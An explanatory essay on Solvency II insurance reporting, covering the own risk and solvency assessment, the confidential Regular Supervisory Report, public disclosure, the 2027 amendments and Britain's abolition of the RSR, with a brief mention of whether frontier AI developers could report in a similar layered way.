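# Layered reporting in Solvency II: the own risk assessment, the supervisory report and the public report, and whether frontier AI could copy them

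## Solvency II and the reports one insurer must write

Solvency II is the European Union's law on the capital, governance, supervision and reporting of insurance companies. Under it, an insurer describes its own risks several times. The insurer publishes one report and sends two more only to its supervisor, the national authority that authorises and oversees it. It also fills in standard data tables, some of which are public.

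Insurers are supervised because they sell a promise. The customer pays first and collects later, if ever, within a year or so for a burst pipe and perhaps forty years later for a life policy. In the meantime, the insurer holds the money and invests it. Insurers in the EU manage around €10 trillion, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026). Few policyholders can judge whether a company will still be able to pay in 2060, and by the time any of them learn that it can't, it will be too late to switch.

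Solvency II aims to protect policyholders and keep the financial system stable, according to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) (the same amending regulation, before it had a number). Solvency II replaced 14 older directives on 1 January 2016. Some insurers have collapsed since then, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) gives those collapses as a reason for more consistent supervision across borders.

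### Own funds and the two capital requirements

An insurer has assets, mostly investments, and liabilities, the largest of which is usually the amount it sets aside for what it owes policyholders. Own funds are roughly what remains after subtracting the liabilities from the assets: the capital available to absorb losses. (Only roughly, because the law adds some items and takes others away. An insurer has to deduct dividends that it expects to pay, for instance.)

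The Solvency Capital Requirement, or SCR, is the amount of own funds an insurer needs in order to survive a very bad year. Its definition is in Article 101 of the Solvency II Directive, and EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* gives the text; EIOPA is the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which drafts technical standards and guidelines for national supervisors and insurers. If $L$ is the fall in the insurer's basic own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the amount for which

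$$P(L \le \text{SCR}) = 99.5\%$$

So the insurer should expect to lose more than its SCR in about one year out of 200. The calculation covers existing business and the new business the insurer expects to write in the next twelve months. The insurer calculates the SCR with either a standard formula or its own internal model that the supervisor has approved. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the original Solvency II Directive, requires the insurer to do this at least once a year and report the result.

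The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is a lower floor. Take an imaginary insurer with own funds of €150 million, an SCR of €100 million and an MCR of €35 million. Its coverage ratio is 150%. If it loses €60 million, its own funds drop to €90 million, which is below the SCR. It can still pay claims and keeps its licence, but it must give its supervisor a realistic recovery plan within two months. If its own funds fall below €35 million, it must produce a short-term finance scheme within one month, and it loses its licence if the breach lasts. The gap between the two requirements gives the supervisor time to act while the insurer still has capital.

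The SCR covers only quantifiable risks over one year, and what it omits matters for reporting. Operational risk includes legal risk but excludes reputational damage and the consequences of strategic decisions. Climate change fits poorly, since much of the damage will come well after the year ends. An insurer could therefore meet its SCR comfortably and still be likely to run into difficulty.

### Three pillars

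Lawyers and supervisors divide Solvency II into three pillars. Pillar 1 contains the capital rules just described. Pillar 2 contains the governance rules, which cover who runs the company, how it manages risk and who checks this. They also require the insurer to carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which it analyses its risks and works out for itself how much capital it needs. The ORSA is supposed to cover the risks missing from the SCR. Pillar 3 covers reporting to the supervisor and disclosure to the public.

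Pillar 3 reports draw their material from the other two pillars. Without these reports, neither the supervisor nor an investor could check an insurer's capital ratio or risk committee. Pillars 2 and 3 overlap slightly. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), written for Europe's actuarial association, counts the guidelines on the ORSA under Pillar 2, while the Dutch supervisor De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB, 2023) includes the ORSA among the things an insurer submits under Pillar 3. Both are right, because the insurer carries out the assessment under Pillar 2 and reports its results under Pillar 3.

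### Four kinds of rule

The rules on reporting come in four kinds of text, and it helps to know which body can change which.

The Directive is the top level, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) adopt it together. It binds the member states, and each of them has to write it into national law. The Delegated Regulation is the next level down. The Commission adopts it under powers that the Directive grants, and it applies directly, without national legislation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) draws on 76 such grants of power, by the Commission's count. Putting everything in a single text was a choice, and the European Parliament and the Council approved of it and insisted that all later changes go into the same document. This regulation is the place to look up what an insurer must report and to whom.

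Technical standards are narrower. EIOPA drafts them and the Commission adopts them, after which they bind insurers like any other regulation. One of them, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/894* (2023), sets out the data tables that insurers file. Guidelines come last, and EIOPA issues them itself. They are not law in the full sense, though supervisors and insurers must make every effort to follow them. By Hadjistyllis's count, EIOPA has consulted on deleting around 83 of the 294 guidelines, on the ground that the revised law or settled practice has made them redundant.

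The Regular Supervisory Report (RSR), a confidential narrative report to the supervisor, shows why the level of legislation matters. Article 35 of the original Directive obliges insurers to give supervisors the information they need but doesn't mention such a report. The Commission introduced the RSR in the Delegated Regulation. The amended rules move it into the Directive, so the Commission could no longer abolish it alone.

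### The list in Article 304

Article 304 of the Delegated Regulation is the closest thing to a table of contents for the whole system. (The Directive has an Article 304 as well, on an unrelated option for equity risk.) In it the European Commission sets out four items that an insurer must submit to its supervisor at set intervals:

- The Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) is the annual public report, of which the supervisor also receives a copy.
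- The RSR covers business, governance, risk, valuation and capital in confidence, and it also takes in whatever the supervisor has allowed the insurer to leave out of the SFCR.
- The ORSA supervisory report gives the supervisor the results of each own risk and solvency assessment.
- The quantitative templates are standard data tables, annual and quarterly, that add detail to the SFCR and the RSR.

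The European Commission kept the same four items in the amended version, except that the SFCR now has two parts, one for policyholders and one for market professionals.

This is a minimum. A supervisor can ask for other material that the insurer's board has prepared or requested. Insurers must also report certain events when they happen, such as one that materially changes their risk profile or solvency, and answer questions during an enquiry.

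The terms "regular supervisory reporting" and "Regular Supervisory Report" (RSR) are easy to confuse. "Regular supervisory reporting" is the title of the chapter that Article 304 opens, and it means all four items. The RSR is just one of them, so a proposal to shorten it is much smaller than a proposal to shorten regular supervisory reporting.

"Layer" is a safer word than "tier" for a set of information prepared for one audience, whether public or confidential, because Solvency II already uses "tier" to classify own funds. Articles 93 to 98 of the Directive sort own funds into three tiers by quality and limit how far each may count towards the capital requirements. Paid-in ordinary share capital, for example, can count as Tier 1.

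### Where the design came from

The split between a private and a public report is older than the regime, which started in 2016. EIOPA's predecessor, the Committee of European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Supervisors, proposed a private "Report to Supervisors" and a public SFCR in its October 2009 advice to the Commission (CEIOPS, 2009).

It gave each report a different purpose. The private report was to contain everything the supervisor regularly needs and to be the starting point for conversation between supervisor and insurer. The public report was to let outsiders analyse the company's solvency. It relied on market discipline, an idea CEIOPS had set out in 2007. If investors and customers can see that an insurer has little spare capital, they may demand better terms or go elsewhere, and an insurer that knows this has a reason to keep more capital. This works only if outsiders read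 the report and act on it, whereas the private report's only reader is the supervisor, which has legal powers and a duty to use them.

CEIOPS also wanted each report to make sense on its own. This meant repeating some material, and the committee tried to limit the burden by giving both reports a similar structure. The supervisor would review both and check that they were consistent.

Most of this survived. The "Report to Supervisors" became the RSR, which still follows the SFCR's broad outline. CEIOPS had divided regular reporting into two categories, each including templates, but the European Commission lists four because it counts the templates and the ORSA supervisory report separately. The additional documents created more overlap. The Commission now concedes that the RSR may repeat information supervisors already have from the templates or the ORSA supervisory report, and it has cut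 the RSR's required contents for that reason.

### Which rules apply when

In December 2026, insurers still report under the existing Solvency II rules, although the texts that amend them are already in force. Directive (EU) 2025/2 entered into force on 28 January 2025, but member states have until 29 January 2027 to adopt the national laws that implement it, and those laws apply from 30 January 2027. The Commission adopted the matching changes to the Delegated Regulation on 29 October 2025 and published them on 18 February 2026 as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269. According to the legal news summary in Lexis+'s *Solvency II*, these changes also apply from 30 January 2027.

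According to EIOPA (2026), the rules that apply to a report depend on the period it covers. Reports on the financial year 2026 follow the old rules, even though insurers will submit and publish them in 2027. Quarterly reports follow the new rules from the first quarter of 2027. Insurers will publish the first SFCR in the new form in 2028, for the financial year 2027. EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026) confirms that the revised reporting guidelines also apply from 30 January 2027, and that the 2015 version applies until then.

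The old rules apply for 2026, with one planned exception. In March 2026 EIOPA sent the Commission draft standards that would drop many templates and let insurers skip the annual ones being dropped a year early. For a single company, as opposed to a group, the draft would cut quarterly templates by 26%, annual templates by 30% and data points by 22%.

The cuts are larger, at 36% of quarterly templates and 44% of annual ones, for "small and non-complex undertakings", a new class of insurer that may use lighter rules. To qualify, an insurer must meet several tests, including a limit of €1 billion set aside for obligations if it sells life insurance, or €100 million in annual premiums if it sells non-life insurance. Pressure for these changes goes back at least to 2021, when a European Commission evaluation found Solvency II broadly effective but its reporting requirements heavier than necessary,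 especially for smaller companies.

The amendments shorten and rearrange the documents, but one company still gives different accounts of the same risks to different readers. This raises two questions. What rules determine whether information goes only to the supervisor or to everyone? And could the reporting of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, be divided among authorities and the public in the same way?

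## The own risk and solvency assessment and its report to the supervisor

The term "own risk and solvency assessment" (ORSA) refers to three things. The first is the process in which staff identify the insurer's risks, project its balance sheet and test it against bad scenarios, and the board discusses the results and changes its plans if necessary. The second is the insurer's internal record of this work, which consists of the data, calculations and judgments behind it and the report to the board. The third is the confidential ORSA supervisory report. The distinction matters because a careless assessment can still produce a polished report.

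Under the current ORSA guidelines, published in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), an insurer should have a written ORSA policy, a record of each assessment, an internal report and a supervisory report. The two reports may be the same document if it is detailed enough for the supervisor. Using one document saves work and makes it harder to tell the board one thing and the supervisor another. But a risk manager who knows the supervisor will read the report may write more blandly for the board.

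EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening the ORSA guidelines, among others. According to Hadjistyllis's summary, European actuaries objected that established practice may be consistent only because the guidelines exist. Insurers should still be able to use one document even if guidelines are deleted, because the Delegated Regulation prescribes the content of the supervisory report and leaves the format to the insurer.

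### What the insurer must assess

The duty to carry out an ORSA comes from Article 45 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). In the version that applies until 30 January 2027, the assessment must cover at least:

- the insurer's overall solvency needs, given its particular risks, the limits on risk that it has approved and its business strategy;
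- whether it complies continuously with the capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions, the amounts it sets aside for what it owes policyholders;
- how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind the SCR.

Overall solvency needs are the insurer's own estimate of the capital it needs. For this estimate, the insurer can look more than one year ahead, use a different confidence level, or include risks that the standard formula omits. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Actuarial Note on ESAP 3 and ORSA*, an educational document for actuaries, lists many ways an ORSA may differ from the official calculation, including the risk measure, the time frame and the treatment of government credit risk. The insurer has a lot of freedom, but it must consider both the short and the long term and be able to demonstrate its methods.

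Continuous compliance concerns the time between official calculations. A comfortable ratio on 31 December is weak evidence that an insurer will still comply the following June, so insurers project their own funds and capital requirements forward to find where they could fall short. Some insurers use adjustments that let them discount long-term liabilities at a higher rate, which lowers the reported value of those liabilities. These insurers must test their compliance with and without the adjustments. An insurer that needs the adjustments to comply is more fragile than its ratio suggests.

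Insurers have to compare their risks with the SCR's assumptions because the standard formula suits a typical insurer, and many insurers differ from that. For instance, the formula has no charge for the risk that an EU government's bonds in its own currency fall in value because investors lose confidence in that government. An insurer with a third of its investments in one such government's bonds has a risk that its SCR leaves out. Insurers with internal models have to make the comparison too, since an insurer's own model can misstate its risks.

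Article 45 also makes the ORSA an integral part of the insurer's business strategy and requires the insurer to take it into account in strategic decisions. This is probably the hardest requirement to check from a document. The best evidence would be a decision that the assessment changed, such as whether to keep selling a product or buy reinsurance.

### What the supervisor receives

Article 306 of the Delegated Regulation, which EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report* reproduces, requires four things in the insurer's report to its supervisor. The insurer must give its results, in words and figures, and the conclusions it drew from them. It must explain its methods and main assumptions. It must state its overall solvency needs and compare them with the regulatory capital requirements and its own funds. It must also describe how far the SCR calculation fails to reflect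 its quantifiable risks, and quantify any significant deviation it has found.

The supervisor already knows the insurer's own funds and SCR from other reports. This report adds the insurer's own estimate of its needs, and the methods and assumptions let the supervisor judge how much to trust that estimate. Risks that nobody can quantify, such as damage to reputation, fall outside the item on quantifiable risks but can still appear among the qualitative results.

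The list is deliberately short. The CRO Forum (2012), a group of insurers' chief risk officers, argued before the regime began that each insurer should tailor the report to its own organisation and risk management. Actuaries were less comfortable with this freedom. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *Report of the ORSA Working Party* (2012) found that most of the available ORSA material was generic, with little formal information on what an ORSA should look like. Article 306 later fixed the contents, but two compliant reports can still look very different.

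### An invented insurer

An insurer with own funds of €480 million and an SCR of €300 million has a coverage ratio of 160% and holds €180 million more than the law requires.

In its ORSA, the insurer finds that the standard formula understates one of its risks, say the government bond risk described above, by €60 million. Its overall solvency needs are therefore €360 million, and the same own funds cover 133% of them.

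The insurer then tests a bad scenario that costs it €90 million, leaving own funds of €390 million. If neither requirement changes as a result of the loss, the position is:

| | Own funds | Compared with the SCR of €300m | Compared with own estimate of €360m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stress | €480m | 160%, surplus €180m | 133%, surplus €120m |
| After the stress | €390m | 130%, surplus €90m | 108%, surplus €30m |

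A supervisor who saw only the SCR ratio would think the insurer could take this loss without much trouble. The ORSA report shows that the insurer itself expects to have only €30 million to spare afterwards. A further loss of €30 million would use up that margin but still leave the SCR ratio at 120%. The report also identifies the risk responsible and gives the insurer's conclusions, so the supervisor can ask why the board is content with the bond holding, or what it would sell first.

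The €60 million is what the risk adds to the total requirement, and it isn't the same as the size of the risk on its own. Capital calculations usually assume that bad things won't all happen at once. If $x$ is the capital for the missing risk by itself and $\rho$ is its correlation with everything else, a common way to combine the two is

$$\text{overall need} = \sqrt{300^2 + 2\rho \cdot 300x + x^2}$$

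With perfect correlation ($\rho = 1$), a missing risk of €60 million brings the total to €360 million, while with no correlation the missing risk would have to be about €199 million to reach that figure. A supervisor who receives only the €360 million total can't tell which correlation the insurer assumed. This is one reason the report has to explain methods and assumptions.

Someone reading only the public report would see the 160%. The European Commission's amended rules require an insurer to describe publicly how it determined its overall solvency needs, but the provision doesn't require it to disclose the amount.

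The 133% may not be accurate either, because it depends on the insurer's own judgment. A competitor with identical risks might have estimated its needs at €330 million or €400 million. An insurer can also conclude that the formula overstates its risks. If this one had estimated its needs at €250 million, it would still have to cover an SCR of €300 million.

### Why the ORSA does not set a capital requirement

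A supervisor can't order an insurer to hold €360 million just because the ORSA gives that figure as the insurer's need. Article 45(7) of the Directive rules out using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement, and allows adjustments to the SCR only under other named articles. For a single insurer, the relevant one is Article 37, which lets the supervisor add an extra amount to the calculated SCR (a capital add-on) in limited circumstances. These can include a significant deviation from the SCR's assumptions. The Directive's introduction, which the Society of Actuaries in Ireland quotes, makes the same point and adds that an ORSA doesn't require an internal model.

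One reason is that if each insurer's own estimate became binding, two insurers with the same risks could face different requirements merely because they used different methods. Binding estimates would also discourage candour. If insurers had to hold capital for every need they found, the insurer in the example would have had to hold €60 million more because it looked carefully at its bonds, while a competitor that didn't look would have faced no increase.

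However, the protection for candour is incomplete. The insurer has told its supervisor in writing that the formula understates a risk by €60 million, and the supervisor could use this as evidence to justify an add-on. An insurer that foresees this may be tempted to produce a lower estimate. The temptation should be weaker than under an automatic rule, because the supervisor has to make a case under Article 37 and may prefer that the insurer reduce the risk instead.

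One drawback of a non-binding estimate is that Article 45 does not stop an insurer with own funds of €340 million from reporting overall needs of €360 million and carrying on, since it still covers its SCR. In practice the supervisor would want an explanation, and the report exists partly to prompt that conversation.

### What changes on 30 January 2027

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) widens the assessment. Article 306 is unchanged, so the supervisory report still covers the same four items, but with more results.

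Every insurer will have to analyse the macroeconomic situation and how the economy and financial markets might develop. The analysis must cover at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, links with other financial firms, climate change, pandemics and other catastrophes. Its depth depends on the insurer's size and risks. Many insurers presumably already cover much of this in their stress tests.

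They must also assess whether they could pay policyholders and other creditors on time, even under stress. An insurer can have plenty of capital and still run out of cash. The insurer in the example might hold much of its money in office buildings, which it couldn't sell quickly if thousands of customers cancelled their policies in the same month.

The insurer must also carry out a macroprudential analysis, which concerns the stability of the financial system as a whole, but only if the supervisor makes a reasoned request. The insurer considers how trouble in the system could affect it, for example through an economic downturn or because many investors hold the same assets, and how its own activities could cause trouble for others. Small and non-complex undertakings are exempt, and other insurers can be exempted if their supervisor approves.

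This gives the ORSA a second use. If forty insurers each plan to sell the same corporate bonds after a downgrade, each plan may look sensible on its own, and only someone who reads all forty will notice that there may be no buyers. Supervisors must combine the results, tell insurers what to consider in future assessments and share their findings with the national authority responsible for financial stability. Each year they must also give EIOPA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, a list of the insurers that received such requests.

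A separate article, Article 45a, covers climate change. All insurers must assess whether they have material exposure to climate risks and justify the answer in the ORSA. Those with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and another in which it goes significantly higher. At least every three years, they must analyse how these scenarios would affect their business and review the scenarios themselves. Small and non-complex undertakings need only do the initial assessment.

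The scenario that limits warming may require rapid economic changes that hurt fossil fuel investments, while the scenario with greater warming means more flood and storm claims for a property insurer. Because the analysis is part of the ORSA, a bad result doesn't raise the SCR.

Insurers will have to start before all the detailed rules are ready. The Commission has postponed the technical standard on managing sustainability risks until October 2027, according to The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025). That standard is meant to explain, among other things, how insurers' plans for these risks relate to the climate analysis in the ORSA.

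### How often an insurer must do it

The 2009 text requires an ORSA "regularly", and without delay after any significant change in the insurer's risk profile. From 30 January 2027, the Directive requires one every year. Small and non-complex undertakings may do it every two years unless the supervisor wants it more often. Some captives (insurers that cover only the risks of the corporate group that owns them) may do the same.

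Larger insurers can also ask for the two-year interval. The European Commission's conditions include a limit of €12 billion in technical provisions for life insurance, or €2 billion in annual premiums for non-life. These limits are twelve and twenty times those for a small and non-complex undertaking. The insurer must also have no more than 5% of its national market, an adequate margin over its SCR and a last ORSA that satisfied the supervisor. If the insurer's risks are low enough, the supervisor can approve the longer interval even when it exceeds the size limits.

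All of these insurers must do an extra ORSA after a significant change. The law doesn't define "significant change" precisely, so companies set their own triggers. The Actuarial Association of Europe gives examples: a 20% fall in share prices, the default of an important reinsurer, the loss of key staff, or a cure for cancer, which would be expensive for a company that pays pensions for life because people would live longer. Sometimes the insurer needs to redo only part of the assessment.

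Another of the association's example triggers is a drop in the SCR ratio below 120%. The invented insurer's ratio was still 130% after the stress, so it wouldn't have reached this trigger, even though its surplus over its own estimate had shrunk from €120 million to €30 million. An insurer that relies on its ORSA would do better to set a trigger based on its own estimate too.

### The deadline for the report

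The European Commission currently gives insurers two weeks to submit the ORSA supervisory report after they conclude the assessment. In Ireland, the two weeks start when the board approves the ORSA, according to PwC's calendar for insurers.

The two-week deadline was in Article 312 of the Delegated Regulation. The amended article contains no deadlines and deals with material changes in years when the insurer submits no Regular Supervisory Report. Lawmakers moved the deadlines to the new Article 35b of the Directive, which doesn't name the ORSA report. Insurers now have 16 weeks after the end of the financial year to submit information required annually or less often, 18 weeks to submit the Regular Supervisory Report, and five weeks after the end of each quarter to submit quarterly information.

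The deadline for reporting ORSA results to the supervisor is most likely 16 weeks after the end of the financial year. Under Article 45(6), insurers report these results as part of the information due under Article 35, and the 16-week limit covers information due annually or less often under paragraphs 1 to 4 of that article. This deadline is an inference from the wording, and it fits the ORSA awkwardly.

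The deadline is ambiguous because an ORSA needn't follow the financial year. Suppose a board approves one in October 2028, based on figures from the end of 2027. If the 16 weeks run from the end of 2028, the insurer can wait until April 2029 to report, about six months after approval instead of two weeks. If they run from the end of 2027, the report was due in April 2028, long before the assessment was finished. The later deadline seems more sensible, because the earlier one would force many insurers to change when they do their assessments.

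The 16-week limit makes even less sense for an extra ORSA after a sudden change, because it isn't annual information. The insurer must carry out the assessment without delay, and the amended Delegated Regulation requires a report for every ORSA. Neither rule gives a number of days, so supervisors may need to set one.

The start date is uncertain too. The longer annual deadlines first apply to year-end 2027, according to the actuarial consultancy Milliman, so a 16-week deadline would first fall in April 2028. For ORSAs completed between 30 January 2027 and the end of that year, the old two-week rule no longer applies, and it is unclear whether its replacement does. An insurer that keeps sending its report within two weeks of board approval is unlikely to have problems with its supervisor.

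## The Regular Supervisory Report and Britain's decision to abolish it

The Regular Supervisory Report (RSR) describes the whole company in prose. In it, the insurer tells its supervisor how the business is doing and where it is heading, who runs it, what risks it faces, how it values its assets and liabilities, and how it plans to stay solvent. The ORSA supervisory report is narrower and covers only the insurer's own assessment of its risks and the capital it needs to hold against them. The quantitative templates are tables of standard data with little room for explanation.

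EU insurers will keep writing the RSR after the rules change on 30 January 2027. British insurers wrote it until the end of 2023, when their regulator stopped collecting it but kept the ORSA report and the public report. So there is now some evidence on whether a supervisor needs the RSR.

### What the insurer has to tell its supervisor

The European Commission set out the report's contents in Articles 307 to 311 of the Delegated Regulation, with one article each on business and performance, governance, risk profile, valuation and capital management. The details below apply to reports on financial years up to 2026. The Commission has reduced the required contents for later years, but the five subjects remain because the European Parliament and Council wrote them into the new Article 35(5a) of the Directive.

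Much of the report is about the future. In the section on business and performance (Article 307), the insurer projects its underwriting results (roughly, premiums less claims and costs) and its investment results over its planning period. It states the interest rate and exchange rate assumptions behind its investment decisions. It also compares the past year's underwriting with its earlier projections and explains the differences. A supervisor who keeps these comparisons can see whether a management team tends to be too optimistic and take that into account when judging its next projections.

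The governance part (Article 308) is the most intrusive. The insurer reports the pay its board members are entitled to and explains any material change since the previous period, whereas the public report covers pay policy. The insurer also names the people responsible for key functions such as risk management. It describes its recent internal audits, the material findings that went to the board and what the company did about them, and says which audits it plans next and why. If the auditors found that the claims department was setting aside too little for injury claims, the supervisor would learn of the finding and could see whether the board had acted, even without having suspected a problem.

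Article 309 requires the insurer to describe its risk profile, reporting separately on underwriting, market, credit, liquidity and operational risk, and on any other material risks. The insurer describes its current risk concentrations and those it expects its strategy to create. It must also report any material reinsurance contract or hedge it is considering, along with the results of its stress tests and the methods it used.

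The short valuation part (Article 310) covers anything important that the insurer hasn't already published, along with assumptions about what managers and policyholders will do, such as how many customers will cancel their life policies if interest rates rise.

In the capital management section (Article 311), the insurer projects its own funds and both capital requirements, and includes its capital plans under stress. It must disclose any intention to repay or raise capital, any reasonably foreseeable risk of breaching either requirement, and its plans for avoiding a breach.

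The invented insurer from the ORSA example had own funds of €480 million and an SCR of €300 million. Suppose that €100 million of those own funds is a subordinated bond (debt that ranks behind policyholders, so it can absorb losses), which the insurer intends to repay in 2029 without replacing, and that the insurer is expanding into commercial property insurance, which will raise its SCR to €340 million. If nothing else changes, its coverage ratio will fall from 160% to 112%. A loss of €90 million, the same as in the earlier stress, would then leave it with own funds of €290 million, or 85% of its SCR. The current 160% ratio does not reflect these plans, but the insurer has to set out the repayment, the expansion and the resulting risk of breaching its SCR in the RSR.

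The supervisor would probably learn most of this from the ORSA report as well, since an ORSA also has to test whether the insurer will keep meeting its requirements. The insurer must also list in the RSR any material risks that the SCR doesn't fully include, which is close to an item in the ORSA report. But the RSR adds a description of how the insurer carries out its ORSA and uses it in decisions, while the ORSA report gives the results.

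Four of the five articles end with a catch-all for "any other material information" on their subject. The Commission defines information as material if omitting or misstating it could influence the supervisor's decisions or judgement. The insurer therefore has to consider what its supervisor would want to know and volunteer it.

### Every three years, or every five

The main rules on timing, for a single insurer, are:

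| | Reports on financial years up to 2026 | Reports under the amended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full RSR | At least every three years; the supervisor can require it for any year | Every three years, or more often if the supervisor requires it; for small and non-complex undertakings, every three years, or up to five with the supervisor's permission |
| Deadline for the RSR | 14 weeks after the financial year ends | 18 weeks |
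| Deadline for annual templates | 14 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Deadline for quarterly templates | Five weeks after the quarter ends | Five weeks |

For a financial year ending on 31 December 2026, the 14-week deadline is 8 April 2027. For one ending on 31 December 2027, the 18-week deadline is 5 May 2028. The European Parliament and Council have also allowed the Commission to extend deadlines in emergencies such as epidemics and natural disasters.

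In years without a full RSR, the insurer currently sends a shorter report on material changes in the same five subjects, with a concise explanation of their causes and effects. The amended Delegated Regulation keeps this requirement, which will matter most for small insurers. One that submits a full report for 2027 and then moves to a five-year cycle won't have to submit another until spring 2033. In the meantime, its supervisor will still get templates and ORSA results, but beyond those it will depend on the insurer's own view of which changes are material.

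The old rules largely let national authorities decide how often insurers had to submit the report, and practice varied. EIOPA's *Findings of the Regular Supervisory Report (RSR) Peer Review Published* (2020) summarises a review of how 31 authorities set the frequency and communicated it to insurers. The review led to 51 recommended actions, according to the news service FIN (2020). EIOPA also promised guidance on a minimum requirement for submitting the full report and on its "mandatory assessment" by authorities, which suggests EIOPA couldn't assume that all authorities assessed the reports they received.

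### The templates beside the narrative

Every insurer fills in the same template cells under the same definitions, and one template lists its investments item by item. A supervisor can therefore quickly add up the whole market's holdings of a particular bond, which it couldn't do from prose reports. The quarterly templates also arrive within five weeks, so they are much more current than the RSR. However, if an insurer sells a third of its shares in March, the templates show the sale but not the reason for it or whether the insurer plans to buy the shares back.

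Under the amended rules, EIOPA will also use combined data from regular supervisory reporting to tell the EU institutions where insurers invest, by sector and region, and what they pay out to shareholders and in bonuses. The European Commission expects the wider reform to leave insurers with more spare capital and wants to know whether they put it into productive investments.

Under the new Article 35a, supervisors can excuse an insurer from some quarterly templates, or from listing items one by one, if the work would be overly burdensome for its size and risks. The excused insurers can't together make up more than 20% of a country's life market, measured by technical provisions, or 20% of its non-life market, measured by premiums. Small and non-complex undertakings have priority for these exemptions. An insurer excused from listing its assets must still be able to produce the list on request.

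The draft standards that EIOPA sent to the Commission in March 2026 would cut the number of templates for a single insurer by more than a quarter but the number of data points by only 22%, so the deleted templates were probably smaller than average, or insurers will have to fill in new cells elsewhere. Milliman's *EIOPA final report on Solvency II review QRT changes* (2026) lists some of what EIOPA dropped after hearing from the industry, such as natural catastrophe reporting by life insurers and the templates on why technical provisions changed over the year.

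When EIOPA consulted on the drafts, the trade body Insurance Europe strongly supported the aim and praised an annex on how supervisors use the templates. But it questioned how much relief insurers would get, partly because EIOPA was also adding new templates.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the standards by early December 2026, so an insurer that stops preparing the annual templates they would remove is relying on a draft. Insurers that hope to skip those templates for 2026 need a decision soon, because the templates are due in early April 2027.

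### Why the British regulator stopped asking

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept Solvency II, including the RSR, as domestic law. In June 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, proposed to abolish both the three-yearly report and the annual report on material changes.

The PRA had several complaints about the RSR. Insurers wrote it in free form and filled it with descriptions of their risk management policies, so the reports were very long. They could be burdensome to prepare and slow for the PRA to analyse. The format and the three-year interval made routine comparison difficult. Subsidiaries could end up repeating what their group had already submitted. Because insurers submitted the full report so rarely, the PRA prioritised other reports when it wanted a timely view of an insurer's risks.

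Some of these complaints are reasons to improve the report rather than abolish it. A regulator can shorten the contents and let a group write a single report. Timing is harder to fix, because an annual RSR would be more current but would also mean three times as many very long documents. The strongest argument for abolition is probably that the PRA had the RSR available and turned to other reports first.

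The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 28 responses to the chapter containing this proposal, according to *PS3/24* (2024), the policy statement announcing its decisions. Nineteen respondents supported removing the RSR, one warned that this would leave a gap in reporting, and another asked for clarification. The support for removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because most respondents to such a consultation are presumably companies that have to write the report, or bodies that represent them.

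The PRA replied that a report every three years wouldn't provide timely information, and that its other reporting changes made the RSR less relevant. It considered that the new rules preserved the information important to supervision, but it gave this assurance only in general terms and didn't go through Articles 307 to 311 to identify another source for each item. It also summarised the warning in a single clause, so it's unclear which information the respondent had in mind.

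Several respondents wanted the change sooner. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, said preparing a report for 2023 would be an unnecessary cost if the PRA no longer needed the data. It also pointed out that the PRA had waived the report for 2019 because of COVID-19. The PRA said the inherited EU legislation didn't let it grant a broad exemption. The Treasury eventually removed the relevant provisions by regulation, and the requirement ended on 31 December 2023, a year before most of the other reporting changes took effect.

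Britain kept the ORSA report and the public report with little argument. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) hadn't proposed any reform of ORSA reporting in that consultation. In a parallel consultation on templates, the PRA recorded that all three respondents who raised the public report wanted to keep it, with various reforms.

It is hard to say how much money abolishing the RSR saved, because the PRA's totals cover its whole package of changes. The PRA estimated that the package would cost the industry between £93 million and £173 million once, and then save about £63 million a year. At that rate it would pay for itself in one and a half to three years, although most of those who commented on the estimates thought they understated the costs. Abolishing the RSR was probably one of the cheaper changes, since insurers would not need new software for it.

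### The narrative that survived

The PRA kept one part of the RSR as a separate report for third-country branches, which are the British branches of insurers based abroad. If such an insurer fails, its home country's law may determine who gets paid first, and British policyholders could rank behind others. The branch therefore has to explain that law, the order in which creditors would receive the assets and any protection for policyholders. The PRA proposed to collect this as free-form prose every three years, with an update after any significant development. This is defensible despite the PRA's complaints about the RSR, because a country's insolvency law changes much more slowly than an insurer's investments.

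Insurers with internal models also still write explanations, though each covers a narrower subject than the RSR did. Each quarter they report changes to the model in a fixed template and attach a narrative, because the PRA found that the template alone didn't leave enough room to explain complex changes. Once a year they explain why their modelled SCR moved, in a format they choose. This replaces an exercise on the sources of profits and losses, whose results used to go into the RSR.

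### Looking for the gap

British supervisors still regularly receive much of the information on the old list from other sources. The ORSA covers future capital needs and risks outside the SCR, and templates cover investments and the components of the SCR. It is less clear where a supervisor would regularly find internal audit findings, board members' pay or reinsurance that the insurer is only considering. The PRA can ask for any of these, but someone there has to think of asking. In the example of the injury claims, a supervisor who had no reason to be suspicious might not request the audit report.

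The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS18/26* (2026), a July policy statement, contains many corrections to the reporting rules, but none of them restores or mentions the RSR. If the PRA had lost important information by abolishing the RSR, one might expect it to have asked for that information again in some other form.

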